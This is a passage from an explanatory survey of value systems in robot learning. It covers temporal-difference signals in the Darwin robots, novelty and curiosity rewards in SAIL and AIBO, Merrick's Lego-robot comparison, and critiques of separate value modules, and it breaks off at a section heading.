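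A robot receives no reward at almost every moment, so to detect a missing reward, a learner has to track when the reward is due as well as whether it is coming. Suppose a light comes on at step 1 and a reward of 1 regularly follows at step 4. A fully trained temporal-difference learner, with no discounting, has an error of +1 when the light comes on, because nothing predicted the light, and an error of 0 when the reward arrives. If the reward doesn't come, the error at step 4 is −1. If it comes one step late, the error is −1 at step 4 and +1 at step 5.

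A negative signal also fixes the toy example. Suppose the sound now comes just before the light, the light starts with a value of 0.5 and the sound with 0, and again no taste follows. The sound's error is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because it led to something with value. The light's error is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, because it led to nothing. If each value moves by half its error, both end the trial at 0.25. The sound has gained value, as in second-order conditioning, but the light has lost some. On further trials without a taste, the light's value keeps halving, and the sound's value also falls toward 0. Acquired value can therefore spread to new cues, but it lasts only if the innately valued event keeps recurring.

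In another paper, Sporns and Alexander, in *Dopamine, reward conditioning, and robot behavior*, say that the dopamine signal "gates" changes in the sensory and motor areas. In a strict gate, connections change only when the signal is present, whereas Darwin VII's *V* returns to 1 between tastes and lets learning continue. A passage from a related article, quoted in a reader's blog post, *embedded neuromodulation* (2007), describes value as a "third factor" in learning, added to the activity of the sending and receiving neurons:

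$$\Delta c_{ij} \propto s_i \times s_j \times \text{value signal}$$

The same passage says that value influences the direction of the change as well as its size. Under this rule, a connection that helped produce a disappointing action can weaken while the neurons on both sides of it are active, whereas Darwin VII's *V* could only make a change larger.

Sporns and Alexander also found that the robot's neuromodulatory system developed differently in different environments. In a version of the model with unpleasant stimuli as well as rewards, the robot learned both approach and avoidance.

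### A robot that rearranged its own rewards

A robot's actions can change its environment, which then changes the robot's predictions. The blog post *embedded neuromodulation* summarizes an experiment by Sporns and colleagues in which a small Khepera robot moved among objects, some of them red. When the robot gripped a red object, a touch sensor delivered a reward that stood for tasting or eating.

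The red objects were spread fairly evenly at the start, so the robot met them at a regular pace. As it moved about and handled them, they ended up in clusters. The robot then went for a while without finding any, and afterward received many rewards in quick succession. The new timing changed the connections that predicted rewards, which changed where the robot went. Sporns and colleagues stress that neither they nor the robot rearranged the objects on purpose, and that they had not adjusted internal settings such as the learning rate.

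The clusters kept the robot in a restricted part of its world. Sporns and colleagues suggested that addiction might work partly like this, with a person's reward-seeking changing their surroundings while lasting changes build up in the brain. They offered this as a hypothesis for later experiments, and a robot gripping red objects is weak evidence about addiction in people. The experiment better supports the narrower point that the designers could not predict the pattern of reward-seeking just from what they had fixed as a reward, because the pattern also depended on a layout of objects that the robot was changing.

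### Darwin X and its three-part learning rule

Darwin X, which Edelman describes alongside Darwin VII, gave the Darwin series a signed prediction error with published equations. Its simulated brain had about 100,000 units and 1.5 million connections, and included a model of the hippocampus, which rats rely on to navigate. The task was a dry version of the Morris water maze, in which a rat swims until it finds a platform hidden under the surface. Darwin X drove around a 16-by-14-foot enclosure with black walls and colored paper on them as landmarks. The "platform" was a two-foot circle of reflective black paper that the camera could not pick out, but an infrared sensor could detect it at close range.

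Two inborn signals provided the anchor. *R*<sup>+</sup> was 1 when the robot was over the platform, and *R*<sup>−</sup> became active when it hit a wall. Both excited the value area *S*. The output area of the simulated hippocampus, CA1, also had plastic connections to *S*, so a familiar place could come to excite it. The learning signal was

$$TD(t) = \begin{cases} R^{+}(t) - S(t-\tau) & \text{if } R^{+} > 0 \\ S(t-\tau) - R^{-}(t) & \text{if } R^{-} > 0 \\ S(t) - S(t-\tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

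The delay τ is 13 simulation cycles, or about 2.6 seconds. The rule treats the activity of the value area 2.6 seconds ago as a prediction and compares it with what has happened since. The numbers in the table are illustrative, with *R*<sup>−</sup> set to 1 in a collision.

| What happens | *S* 2.6 seconds earlier | Now | *TD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot finds the platform by surprise | 0 | *R*<sup>+</sup> = 1 | +1 |
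| It finds the platform where it expected to | 0.9 | *R*<sup>+</sup> = 1 | +0.1 |
| It expected the platform, but the expectation comes to nothing | 0.9 | *S* = 0 | −0.9 |
| It reaches a more promising place | 0.2 | *S* = 0.7 | +0.5 |
| It hits a wall, having expected nothing | 0 | *R*<sup>−</sup> = 1 | −1 |
| It hits a wall, having expected the platform | 0.9 | *R*<sup>−</sup> = 1 | −0.1 |

If the robot stands where the platform used to be and the place still excites *S* to 0.9, the error *TD* is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the robot learns nothing from the platform's absence. The error turns negative only when *S* falls, for instance because the robot has moved away. A textbook learner with a discount factor of 0.9 would have an error of 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09 at every step of waiting, so its mistaken expectation would slowly weaken.

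The last row looks wrong. A robot that hits a wall when it expected the platform should get a more negative learning signal than one that expected nothing. The standard formula gives −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, but Darwin X's rule gives only −0.1. That result would make sense if an *S* of 0.9 meant the robot had predicted the wall, since it would have little to learn from a collision it predicted. But *S* is the average activity of a group of units, which can't be negative, and a place that predicts the platform could also produce an *S* of 0.9. The learning signal *TD* can be positive or negative, but the value area it depends on still responds to good and bad events alike, as in Darwin VII.

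### From the signal to a route

*TD* enters the rule for changing connections in the place where *V* used to be:

$$\Delta c_{ij}(t+1) = \eta\, s_i(t)\, TD(t)\, \mathrm{BCM}(s_i) - \varepsilon\,\big(c_{ij}(t) - c_{ij}(0)\big)$$

The formula again omits the activity of the sending unit, although Edelman's description includes it. Unlike in Darwin VII, a fully predicted reward doesn't strengthen any connections, because only the decay remains when *TD* is 0. The learned connections then weaken slightly until the platform becomes a little surprising again. The decay is also no longer multiplied by the value signal, so an important event doesn't speed up forgetting as it did in Darwin VII.

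This rule governs the connections from CA1 to the value area and to the area that chooses a heading. When the robot first finds the platform by chance, *TD* is close to 1. The CA1 units active there gain influence over *S* and over the heading units active at the time. On a later trial, some of those CA1 units are also active at a nearby place and excite *S* a little. *TD* then turns positive before the robot reaches the platform, and the connections active at that nearby place strengthen too. Value can thus spread outward from the platform, as it spread from the taste to the sound in Darwin V.

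Every 39 cycles, or about eight seconds, Darwin X stopped, turned to face three possible headings in succession and measured how strongly the heading area responded to each. It then chose a heading at random, with a probability proportional to *e* raised to 40 times the activity it produced. If one heading produced an activity of 0.10 and another 0.05, the robot was *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, times as likely to take the first. Before training, the responses were similar and the robot wandered, but small differences learned in training were enough to direct it.

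Edelman's group trained nine subjects, again with different random wiring and experiences. Each had 16 trials from four starting points, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per trial. The median search time fell 58%, from 532.1 seconds in the first four trials to 223.5 seconds in the last four, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). In the second half of training, the robots generally drove straight to the platform from several starting points.

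The result shows that the whole system learns. It is weaker evidence that the signed signal contributed, because Edelman's supplement compares late trials with early ones but doesn't compare Darwin X with a version that used Darwin VII's unsigned *V*. The hippocampal model also had plastic connections that didn't depend on value, and these may account for part of the improvement.

### What had changed since Darwin VII

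By Darwin X, the signal that drove learning had become signed and predictive. It could weaken the connections behind a choice that turned out worse than predicted, and it responded to a change in expected reward before any reward arrived. Its triggers had also come to depend on the robot's history. In Darwin VII, the engineers could largely say in advance what would activate the value system, because taste was the main trigger. In Darwin X, they could say that the platform and the walls would activate it, but the places that came to excite *S* depended on each subject's wiring and the paths it had taken, so someone would have to examine the trained robot to identify them.

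The engineers still decided that the platform was good and the walls were bad. Krichmar and Röhrbein point out that the signal need not concern reward, since novelty, harm and uncertainty can carry value too. They describe one of Krichmar's robots, in which dopamine stood for reward, serotonin for avoiding harm, and acetylcholine and noradrenaline for novelty. The robot's behavior emerged from how these interacted. Friston later proposed replacing value with evidence.

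Neuroroboticists still work with these ideas. To study disorders of the dopamine system, some raise or lower simulated dopamine in a robot and see when the robot stops switching sensibly between behaviors. Researchers who train artificial neural networks borrow neuromodulation to keep a network from losing old skills while it learns new ones. Wu has built the 1994 model's connection from vision to the amygdala into a new simulation and argues that cognition begins at this connection, because it lets a system learn from its own anticipations. Wu also describes those anticipations as feelings, but the 1994 comparison can't support that because it measured only how well the model learned.

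## Developmental robots: novelty, curiosity and a teacher's reward as value

Darwin X found its own routes, but Edelman's group had chosen the task. Developmental roboticists wanted robots to learn without a set task. In *Science* in 2001, John Weng of Michigan State University and six co-authors, including Sporns, proposed a research program called autonomous mental development. A programmer writes one developmental program that isn't designed for any particular task, and the robot then learns continuously from its surroundings and the people in them. The program includes a value system that selects what the robot learns from.

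Marshall, Blank and Meeden, who built their own self-motivated robot controller, credit Weng and his coworkers with starting this line of research. The idea soon became standard. In their survey *Developmental robotics* (2003), Lungarella, Metta and colleagues list value systems among ten facets of development, along with others such as self-exploration and social interaction. They define value systems as mediating "environmental saliency" and modulating learning, and cite Sporns and Alexander's dopamine robot as the reference.

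In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) explain that engineers normally write a reward for each task and, if the task is hard, a series of easier versions for practice. This is manageable for one or two tasks, but a robot that learns for a lifetime might have to learn thousands. Engineers are also bad at judging which tasks will be easy for a robot, so they may teach them in the wrong order. Infants learn without such lessons, often ignoring the toys that adults choose for them and playing with keys or magazines for no reward except the play. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore wanted to give robots intrinsic motivation, which is reward computed inside the learner from novelty, interest, competence or learning progress.

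This is a good argument against writing a separate reward for every task. Only experiments can show whether one general-purpose signal can replace those rewards and lead to skills that people need.

### A trainer's buttons and a robot's boredom

Weng's group had a human-sized robot called SAIL (Self-organizing, Autonomous, Incremental Learner), with two cameras for eyes and 28 touch sensors. In *Novelty and Reinforcement Learning in the Value System of Developmental Robots*, Huang and Weng (2002) gave it a value system to signal salient inputs, modulate how inputs lead to actions, and evaluate candidate actions. The value area in Darwin VII did something like the first two, but it never compared actions.

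The programmer supplies the innate part by making signals from some sensors count as positive or negative, so that pain is negative and a sweet taste is positive. Responses also fade with repetition, which psychologists call habituation. For example, a baby looks at something new for a long time, then for less and less time if it never changes.

SAIL gets its habituation from prediction. For each situation it recognizes, it stores a list of possible actions. With each action it stores a prediction of what it will sense next and a Q-value, which estimates how good the action is in that situation. After acting, it measures novelty as the gap between the prediction and what its sensors report:

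$$n(t) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\big(x'_j(t) - x_j(t+1)\big)^2}{\sigma_j^2(t)}}$$

Here *m* is the number of sensor readings, which are mostly pixels. For each reading, *x′<sub>j</sub>* is the predicted value, *x<sub>j</sub>* is the actual value and σ<sub>j</sub> is the typical size of recent errors. Novelty is 0 if every prediction is exact and 2 if every prediction is off by twice its usual error.

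A human trainer has two buttons. "Good" sets a reward *r* to 1 and "bad" sets a punishment *p* to −1. The value system adds these to novelty:

$$R(t) = \alpha\, p(t) + \beta\, r(t) + (1-\alpha-\beta)\, n(t)$$

Huang and Weng gave punishment the largest weight, α, and novelty the smallest, because punishment usually changes an animal's behavior fastest. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for punishment, 0.3 for reward and 0.2 for novelty. A robot that stares at a moving toy with a novelty of 1 gets 0.2. If the trainer also presses "bad", the robot gets −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. If the robot turns to a completely familiar view and the trainer presses "good", it gets 0.3. The trainer can therefore normally overrule the robot's curiosity, but novelty has no upper limit, and with these weights a novelty above 2.5 would outweigh a punishment.

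*R* is still only the reward for one moment. To rank actions, SAIL feeds it into Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

The new Q-value of action *a* in situation *s* mixes the old one with a new estimate, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, *s′*. In the simulations, the learning rate η was 0.8 and the discount factor γ was 0.9. Updating every situation would have been too slow for a robot acting in real time, so the program passes rewards back only along a list of recently visited situations.

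The robot then picks an action at random, with probability proportional to *e*<sup>*Q*/*T*</sup>, where *T* is a setting called temperature. Darwin X picked a heading in much the same way. At the starting temperature of 10, an action with a Q-value of 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely as one with a Q-value of 0. Lower temperatures make the robot favor the better action more strongly.

"Value" here covers three things: the salience signaled by novelty, the reward delivered by the buttons, and the future reward predicted by *Q*. A person can also use the buttons to change what SAIL prefers while it is running.

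### Where SAIL looked

Huang and Weng first tested the system in simulation. The robot could face in seven directions, and at each step it could keep its head still, turn 30 degrees left or turn 30 degrees right. Staring started with a Q-value of 1 and turning with a value of 0, so the robot tended to stare at first. As its predictions improved, novelty fell, and so did the value of staring. The two turns briefly gained value because their results were unfamiliar, and then lost it too. After about 300 steps, with nothing left to discover and nobody pressing a button, all three values were close to 0 and the robot moved its head more or less at random.

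Next the trainer rewarded left turns and punished everything else, and the robot came to turn left most often. Oddly, the *Q* values of the punished actions settled near 0 instead of below it, possibly because *Q* also counts the best action that follows, so even a punished action keeps some value if the robot can turn left afterward.

Huang and Weng then put a moving toy straight ahead of the robot, and it learned to stare at the toy. When they rewarded right turns and punished staring, the robot turned right almost every time, although the toy was as novel as before.

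They repeated the work on the physical robot. After five minutes of free exploration, a trainer moved a toy beside SAIL and rewarded the robot for looking at it, and SAIL kept its head still for about 20 steps. When the toy moved to the left, SAIL mostly turned left. In another trial, SAIL stared at the toy until step 205, when the trainer began to punish staring and reward turning. The value of staring became negative, and the turn that had earned the most rewards ended up with the highest value. The learning rate dropped from 0.9 to about 0.3 whenever the trainer gave rewards, so that SAIL would remember them longer than it remembered novelty.

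These trials demonstrate that the system works as designed, and Huang and Weng claim no more than that. SAIL had three actions, and the group limited it to fewer than 50 recognizable situations because people kept walking in and out of the room. Choosing where to look also falls far short of acquiring skills that nobody planned.

### Why surprise attracts a robot to noise

In the simulation, the "moving toy" was a picture that the program picked at random each time the robot looked straight ahead. The robot could never predict the next picture, so staring at it stayed novel, just as staring at television static would have.

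The formula for novelty makes this attraction permanent. If a pixel flickers at random, the error in predicting it is always about as large as usual, so the ratio inside the square root stays near 1 no matter how long the robot watches. The ratio falls to 0 only for a view that the robot can predict exactly.

Oudeyer and colleagues classify the novelty drives of Weng's group, Marshall's group and others as error maximization. A robot with such a drive chooses the action whose result it expects to predict worst. They imagine one that discovers it can run fast into a wall. Each bounce depends on details of the robot's body and the wall that it can't measure, so it can't predict the bounces and keeps running into the wall. They acknowledge that many of these robots have other drives, or a trainer, to pull them away, but a robot that needs a person to do this is not learning on its own.

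Their remedy is to reward the robot for a fall in its error. The numbers below are made up to show the difference.

| Activity | Error earlier | Error now | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running into a wall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Learning to reach a toy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Looking at a blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for progress picks the toy because it is improving only at that activity, while one rewarded for error picks the wall.

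Progress is harder to measure than it looks in the table. Kaplan and Oudeyer's earlier design compared the robot's current error with its error a little while ago, regardless of what it was doing at either time. That works for a robot with a single activity. But if a robot with several activities stops running into a wall and starts looking at a blank wall, its error drops from 0.9 to 0, and it gets a large reward without having learned anything. It would then be rewarded for continuing to switch between activities. To avoid this, the robot has to compare its errors in similar situations, and it has to work out for itself which situations are similar.

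### Learning progress, step by step

Oudeyer and colleagues call their solution Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. It works like this:

1. The robot stores every experience as a record of what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. At first all the records belong to one region.
2. When a region holds too many records, the program splits it in two. It tries cutting along each sensor and motor setting and keeps the cut that makes the outcomes within each half most alike.
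3. Each region has its own predictor, trained only on that region's records. After every action the program adds the predictor's squared error to the region's list.
4. The program averages the recent errors in the list, typically about 25 of them, and compares the result with the same average 15 predictions earlier.
5. The robot considers a set of possible actions, finds the region each would fall into, and usually takes the one whose region has shown the most progress. Some of the time it acts at random.

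If *ē* is the average error, the reward in step 4 is

$$L(t) = \bar e(t-15) - \bar e(t)$$

If the average falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the robot gets a reward of 0.2, and if the average rises, the reward is negative. In a region of pure noise the average fluctuates slightly, so the robot may get a small reward by chance, but it can't keep getting rewards there.

How the regions split matters as much as the formula. If biting at a toy and biting at empty air fall in the same region, their errors mix, and the program can't detect that the robot is improving at one of them. As regions split, the program distinguishes more kinds of situations, and the rewards change. Two robots with the same formula but different histories can therefore find different things rewarding.

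In one test, a simulated two-wheeled robot had to predict its distance from a nearby toy. The robot could make sounds, and their pitch controlled the toy, but the robot started with no information about this effect. One range of pitches made the toy move at random. Another made it jump to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. A third made it stop, so the distance depended on how the robot drove.

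For about 250 steps, the robot tried everything. Then it concentrated on the sounds that brought the toy to it, and once it could predict those, it moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy. It rarely made the sounds that led to random movement. Over 100 runs, it learned the driving problem about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random, and predicted slightly better in the end. It was slower at the start because it spent its early steps on the easy sounds, while the random robot spent a third of its time on the harder ones.

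### The play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues then put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat. It could turn its head, swipe with a leg, and crouch and bite, but not walk. Its three sensors detected whether it saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. One toy was suitable for biting and another for swiping at.

In the run described in detail, AIBO began with random actions, then spent a while just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, mostly at nothing, and swiped without looking where. It then looked closely at one of the objects, learned to bite the biteable toy, and finally learned to hit the other toy while facing it. Its reward was not defined in terms of biting or hitting toys.

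Each run took most of a day, so the researchers built a simulation of the mat from several thousand recorded actions and ran the simulation 200 times. The full sequence, from looking, to aimless biting and swiping, to well-aimed biting and swiping, appeared in 34% of runs. Every run included a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% included one of successful swiping. Some runs took quite different courses, and Oudeyer and colleagues compare this with infants, most of whom sit before they crawl, while a few crawl first.

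These results are better evidence for open-ended learning than SAIL's, because the robot moved through several stages without anyone changing its task or surroundings. But the designers still strongly influenced the outcome. They supplied ready-made bites and swipes and a sensor for each, and they let the toys come to rest before every new action, so the robot never had to plan ahead. Its curiosity was general, but it had little to explore on the mat except biting and swiping.

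Unlike Darwin VII, which acquired a lasting preference for stripes, AIBO also did not acquire one for biting. Its reward for biting disappeared once its predictions stopped improving, and it moved on to other activities. That suits a robot that is supposed to keep learning. An owner who wanted the robot to keep doing a useful task after mastering it would have to add another reward. Oudeyer and colleagues note that one can combine learning progress with other rewards in a weighted sum, as Huang and Weng did with novelty.

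### The kinds of developmental value system

By 2010 there were many such designs. In *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) had already drawn up a typology of the computational approaches. In *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, Merrick (2010) sorts value systems more broadly, by the kind of theory behind them. Her biological class covers models of neuromodulation and bodily drives, her cognitive class covers curiosity and related motives, and her social class covers motives that depend on other agents. She divides the cognitive class further, following Oudeyer and colleagues.

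| Kind | What the system responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulatory | Events that excite a model of the brain's diffuse signaling | Darwin V |
| Drive-based | A bodily variable, such as energy, leaving its proper range | Simulated creatures that must keep themselves fed |
| Error-maximizing | Results that the robot predicts badly | The novelty part of SAIL's reward |
| Progress-maximizing | Falling error, whatever the activity | Kaplan and Oudeyer's earlier design |
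| Progress within similar situations | Falling error in one kind of situation | AIBO on the play mat |
| Social | What other agents do or have already done | Software agents that look for novelty as a group |

Merrick also mentions theories that combine these kinds, such as Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, and says that building a combined artificial value system is an open problem. SAIL combines two sources simply, by adding a trainer's judgment to novelty. Marshall and colleagues set two pressures against each other, one to predict the environment accurately and one to seek novelty, and compare the result to an arms race.

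### Four value systems on one Lego robot

Merrick defines a value system as "a subsystem that mediates the saliency of environmental stimuli" for an agent or robot. Her definition is close to Lungarella and colleagues', but she adds that the value system triggers the formation of goals, which a separate behavioral system then pursues. Nobody could say which designs worked best because each had been tested on a different robot, with a different learning method and measure of success, so she ran four of them on the same robot with the same learning rule.

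The robot, built from a Lego Mindstorms kit, looked roughly like a crab. One motor drove its left legs and another its right legs. It could sense the position and movement of the motors, and its own tilt and acceleration. A program grouped these readings into recognizable postures, and Q-learning linked each posture to actions. The four systems differed only in the reward they supplied:

- **Novelty** was high for postures that the robot had never met or had not met for a long time. It fell while a posture lasted and recovered afterward.
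- **Interest** was highest for moderately novel postures. It was negative for very familiar ones, which Merrick calls an aversion to low novelty.
- **Competence** rewarded the robot while it was still getting better at predicting its own motivation, and punished it otherwise.
- **Random** reward was a number between −1 and 1 drawn afresh at each step, for comparison.

Merrick ran each system five times for 4,000 steps, or about half an hour. She looked for repeated sequences of postures, called cycles, and measured stability as the share of time the robot spent in them.

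All three motivated systems produced significantly more stable behavior than random reward did. She found no statistical difference in stability among the three and no clear difference in the number of different cycles learned, and all of them spent more than half their time exploring. With novelty or interest as its reward, the robot practiced a cycle briefly and came back to it up to three times, whereas with competence it practiced each cycle for longer and usually only once. The cycles mostly had one action under random reward, two under interest or competence, and three under novelty.

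With five runs per system, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The same caution applies to Merrick's most surprising finding, that novelty did at least as well as interest despite noisy sensors. Researchers had expected noise to distract a novelty-seeking robot. Merrick suggests that random readings don't recur consistently enough for the robot to learn any action that produces them.

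That explanation fits Huang and Weng's result if we consider the source of the randomness. In their simulation, the robot could get a surprise whenever it liked by looking straight ahead, so there was one reliable action to reinforce. The robot that Oudeyer and colleagues imagined could do the same by bouncing off a wall. The noise in Merrick's sensors was spread over everything the robot did, so no action produced more of it than another. Her program also grouped similar readings together, which would have hidden small fluctuations. Novelty-seeking may therefore be quite safe with noisy sensors and still fail badly when a robot can reliably find surprises by looking at something like a television.

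### Why the crab never walked

The robot learned to raise and lower its legs, usually by stopping one motor and running the other back and forth, but it did not learn to walk with any of the systems. A few cycles were long, with up to 106 postures, but had no apparent use. Merrick calls the outcome "disappointing", because her simpler Ant robot had learned a ten-posture walking cycle with a variant of the competence reward.

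The Ant had a single motor for all its legs, so it did not have to coordinate them. The variant reward also favored movement by punishing the Ant for holding a posture. All Q-values started at 1, which made every untried action look promising. On the Crab, the same scheme led to so much exploration that behavior was very unstable early on. The Crab ended up with about 600 recognizable postures, compared with about 300 under the other systems.

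Merrick's explanation is that none of the value systems kept the robot's attention on one thing consistently enough. She points out that a few hundred postures should be a manageable learning problem. But walking takes many movements in the right order with both motors, and the reward for each movement kept changing as the robot got used to it. The program could also store only one set of habits, so new learning altered what the robot had already learned. No part of the reward depended on travelling any distance, so a robot that seeks novelty could find waving a leg in a new way as rewarding as taking a step.

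### The robot that never moved

When the interest function lacked the aversion to familiar postures, the robot kept its starting posture for its entire life. This made its behavior extremely stable, and Merrick warns against interpreting stability scores without looking at what the robot does.

The cause was a small difference in value. As the starting posture grew familiar, interest in it dropped almost to zero but stayed slightly positive, while every action the robot hadn't tried had a Q-value of exactly 0. The program always took the action with the highest Q-value, with no random choices, so it didn't choose the untried actions.

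Suppose the reward for staying put is 0.1, the Q-value moves halfway toward the reward each time, and later rewards don't count. The value of staying rises from 0 to 0.05, then to 0.075, then to 0.0875. Untried actions have a value of 0, so the robot stays. If the robot is given an aversion to this overly familiar posture, the reward for staying becomes −0.5, and the value of staying drops from 0.0875 to about −0.21. An untried action is now the better choice, so the robot moves.

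The function could have been harmless in a different learner. If the robot had sometimes acted at random, it would have left its posture and found more interesting ones. Giving untried actions a starting value of 1 would also have got it moving. Merrick preferred the aversion because it makes exploration follow from the theory of motivation rather than from chance. That is a reasonable choice, but it means the value system was fixing a problem that the learning rule had created. Somebody who inspected only the interest function would have predicted a mildly curious robot, not one that stayed in its posture.

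### Goals that a robot sets for itself

In all these robots, motivation depends on what has already happened. SAIL needs a stored prediction before it can be surprised, and AIBO needs a list of past errors. Merrick proposes that a robot which remembers its skills could set itself goals it has never experienced, for example by joining two sequences it has only experienced separately. A Lego crab loses nothing by lying still unless its designer's formula penalizes it, and Merrick also wants to add internal variables such as energy, heat and balance so that a robot can gain or lose by what it does.

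Yang's survey of robotic value systems, which builds on Merrick's later survey from 2017, describes the same ambition as lifelong open-ended learning autonomy, with the discovery of goals at its center. Yang regards it as unsolved. Arranging goals and subgoals in a robot's motivational system is especially hard when its situations are continuous and ambiguous, as they are outside simulation. Newer robots increasingly use large language models as planners, which turn a request into a sequence of steps that lower-level skills can carry out. These robots can do far more than bite and swipe. But such a planner starts from a request, so it helps a robot reach a goal, and where goals come from when nobody asks for anything is still an open question.

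Yang's survey also shows how much broader the term "value system" has become. It keeps the distinction between innate and acquired value and reproduces SAIL's design as an example, but it also describes a robot's value system as reflecting the robot's "self-awareness, trust, ethics, knowledge, motivations, and needs". SAIL's value system consists of a measure of surprise, two buttons and a table of Q-values, so any ethics in it would have come from the person pressing the buttons.

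## The objection that a separate value system cannot judge for the agent

In all the robots described so far, one part of the system evaluates what happens and another part acts. This division is popular among roboticists who stress the role of the body, even though they have long criticized AI programs in which a central module interprets the world and issues orders. Rohde and Di Paolo (2006), in *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*, call its popularity astonishing. One of their examples is *Understanding Intelligence* (1999), a book by Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier that did much to promote the embodied approach. Pfeifer and Scheier hold that an autonomous agent needs "a means of 'judging' what is good for it and what is not", and that a value system provides one.

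*Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems* (Barandiaran, 2004) gives the learning rule these systems use. Like the "third factor" rule, it multiplies the value signal by the activity of the two connected neurons, but it averages that activity over the time of the action, so a signal that arrives afterward can still change the connections that produced the action. Pfeifer and Scheier call a value system that directs learning in this way explicit. They call built-in reactions that bring the robot into useful situations implicit value systems. By these definitions, Darwin VII's value area is explicit and its fixed connections from taste to movement are implicit.

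Pfeifer and Scheier themselves described a trade-off between specificity and generality. A very specific value system, such as one that responds only when the hand is near an object, will produce reaching and little else. A very general one doesn't constrain the robot enough. Merrick's crab, for example, had a general reward for novelty or interest and never learned to walk. A designer who wants a particular skill can narrow the value system, but then has to know in advance which skill is worth having.

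### Rutkowska's "ghost in the machine"

Julie Rutkowska, who studied infant development at the University of Sussex, thought the problem was deeper than finding the right level of generality. In a 1996 talk, *Computation, Dynamics and Sensory-Motor Development*, she asked whether Darwin III's value networks were a vestigial "ghost in the machine", and she repeated the question in a 1997 paper, *What's Value Worth?* The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the phrase to mock the idea of a mind that sits inside the body and operates it.

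Rutkowska's main example is Darwin III's arm. The group gave the simulation a "value scheme", her term for a value system's built-in response to one kind of event, which treated the hand being near an object as good. With the scheme disconnected, the arm did not learn to reach at all. Rutkowska concludes that an observer's description of the task had become a working part of the machine. The scheme specifies when movements have succeeded, which to her looks like deciding the outcome of development in advance, even though it does not plan the movements as a goal in a classical AI program would. She calls crediting the scheme to evolution "buck passing", because it only raises the question of how the scheme evolved.

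She also doubts that Darwin III acquires a skill rather than tuning one it already has, and compares it with newly hatched chicks. A chick's pecks at grain are scattered at first and land closer together after a couple of weeks. If the chick wears prisms that shift its vision sideways, the pecks still converge, but on a spot beside the grain. Practice makes the chick's existing coordination more consistent but does not correct its aim. This comparison may favor Darwin III. A value scheme that responds only when the hand is near the object would not strengthen movements that consistently missed, so a Darwin III with shifted vision, unlike the chick, could probably learn to compensate.

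Rutkowska's last complaint, and the hardest to answer, is that infants surely can't have a value scheme for every behavior they come to display. Scheier and Pfeifer had built a robot that learned which objects to grasp, push or ignore, with one explicit value scheme for grasping and another for pushing. Infants also slap and shake things. The robot could make these movements by chance, but it could never learn them as habits because nothing in it would reinforce them. In 1997 Rutkowska asked for "some more general purpose style of value". The robot dog on the play mat, with its reward for learning progress, later partly met this request.

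### A robot that estimates its own success

Rutkowska's argument leaves open whether a value system could work if it were an ordinary part of the agent, dependent on the agent's body and habits like every other part. Rohde and Di Paolo, also at Sussex, built a minimal example to find out. Yamauchi and Beer, and later Tuci, Quinn and Harvey, had already shown that behavior and learning don't need separate mechanisms. They evolved networks that could learn even though their connection strengths never changed, because the networks' ongoing activity carried the effects of past experience.

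Rohde and Di Paolo simulated a round robot with two wheels and two light sensors. Each sensor was either on or off, so it could not measure how bright or how close a light was. The robot had to drive to lights that appeared one at a time in random places. One extra neuron, the estimator, had to indicate how close the robot had come to the light. Its output did not affect the wheels or anything else in the robot.

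They did not design the network that controlled the robot. They started with a population of 30 random networks, tested each one, kept the best third, and filled the next generation with mutated copies. The score for each trial was

$$F = F_D F_E + 0.001\, F_D$$

*F<sub>D</sub>* measures how well the robot approached the lights. Apart from a penalty for turning too much, it is the average of 1 minus the current distance divided by the starting distance, so being halfway to the light counts as 0.5. *F<sub>E</sub>* measures how well the estimator tracked both the robot's progress and the speed of that progress. The two scores are multiplied, so a network needs both abilities to score well. The small second term rewards networks that can find lights but can't yet estimate anything, so evolution can select for approaching lights before estimation has evolved.

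The network that Rohde and Di Paolo describe in detail has no hidden neurons and no loops, so it keeps almost no memory. Its estimator depends only on which sensors are on.

| Light reaches | Estimate | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor | About 0 | Drives slowly forward, turning slightly right |
| Right sensor only | About 0 | Turns sharply right |
| Both sensors | About 0.5 | Drives almost straight, drifting right |
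| Left sensor only | About 0.8 | Turns left |

The estimator followed the robot's real progress remarkably well, and the last column shows why. Without that column, the estimates look absurd, since a light on the left is no closer than a light on the right.

When a new light appears, the robot turns right until its left sensor detects the light. The sensors point 60 degrees to either side and each covers a half circle, so both detect the light when it is within 30 degrees of straight ahead. The robot then drives almost straight but drifts right, so the light moves left, out of the right sensor's range. The robot turns left until both sensors detect the light again, then drives on as before. When it reaches the light, it circles the light counterclockwise.

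So for this robot, a dark left sensor usually means it hasn't found the light yet, both sensors on means it is on its way, and only the left sensor on mostly means it has arrived. The estimate also rises gradually during the approach, because near the light a short drive shifts the light's direction by a large angle, which makes the straight stretches shorter. If both sensors are on 80% of the time and only the left one is on for the rest, the average estimate is 0.56. If the shares are reversed, it is 0.74.

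In one trial a new light appeared on the robot's left. The robot was far from it, but the estimate stayed high. Rohde and Di Paolo prefer not to call this an error, because the robot would soon reach the light, which justified the estimate's "optimism". The estimate measured distance poorly but was a reasonable forecast of success. In reinforcement learning terms, it behaved more like a value function than a reward.

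### Semantic drift

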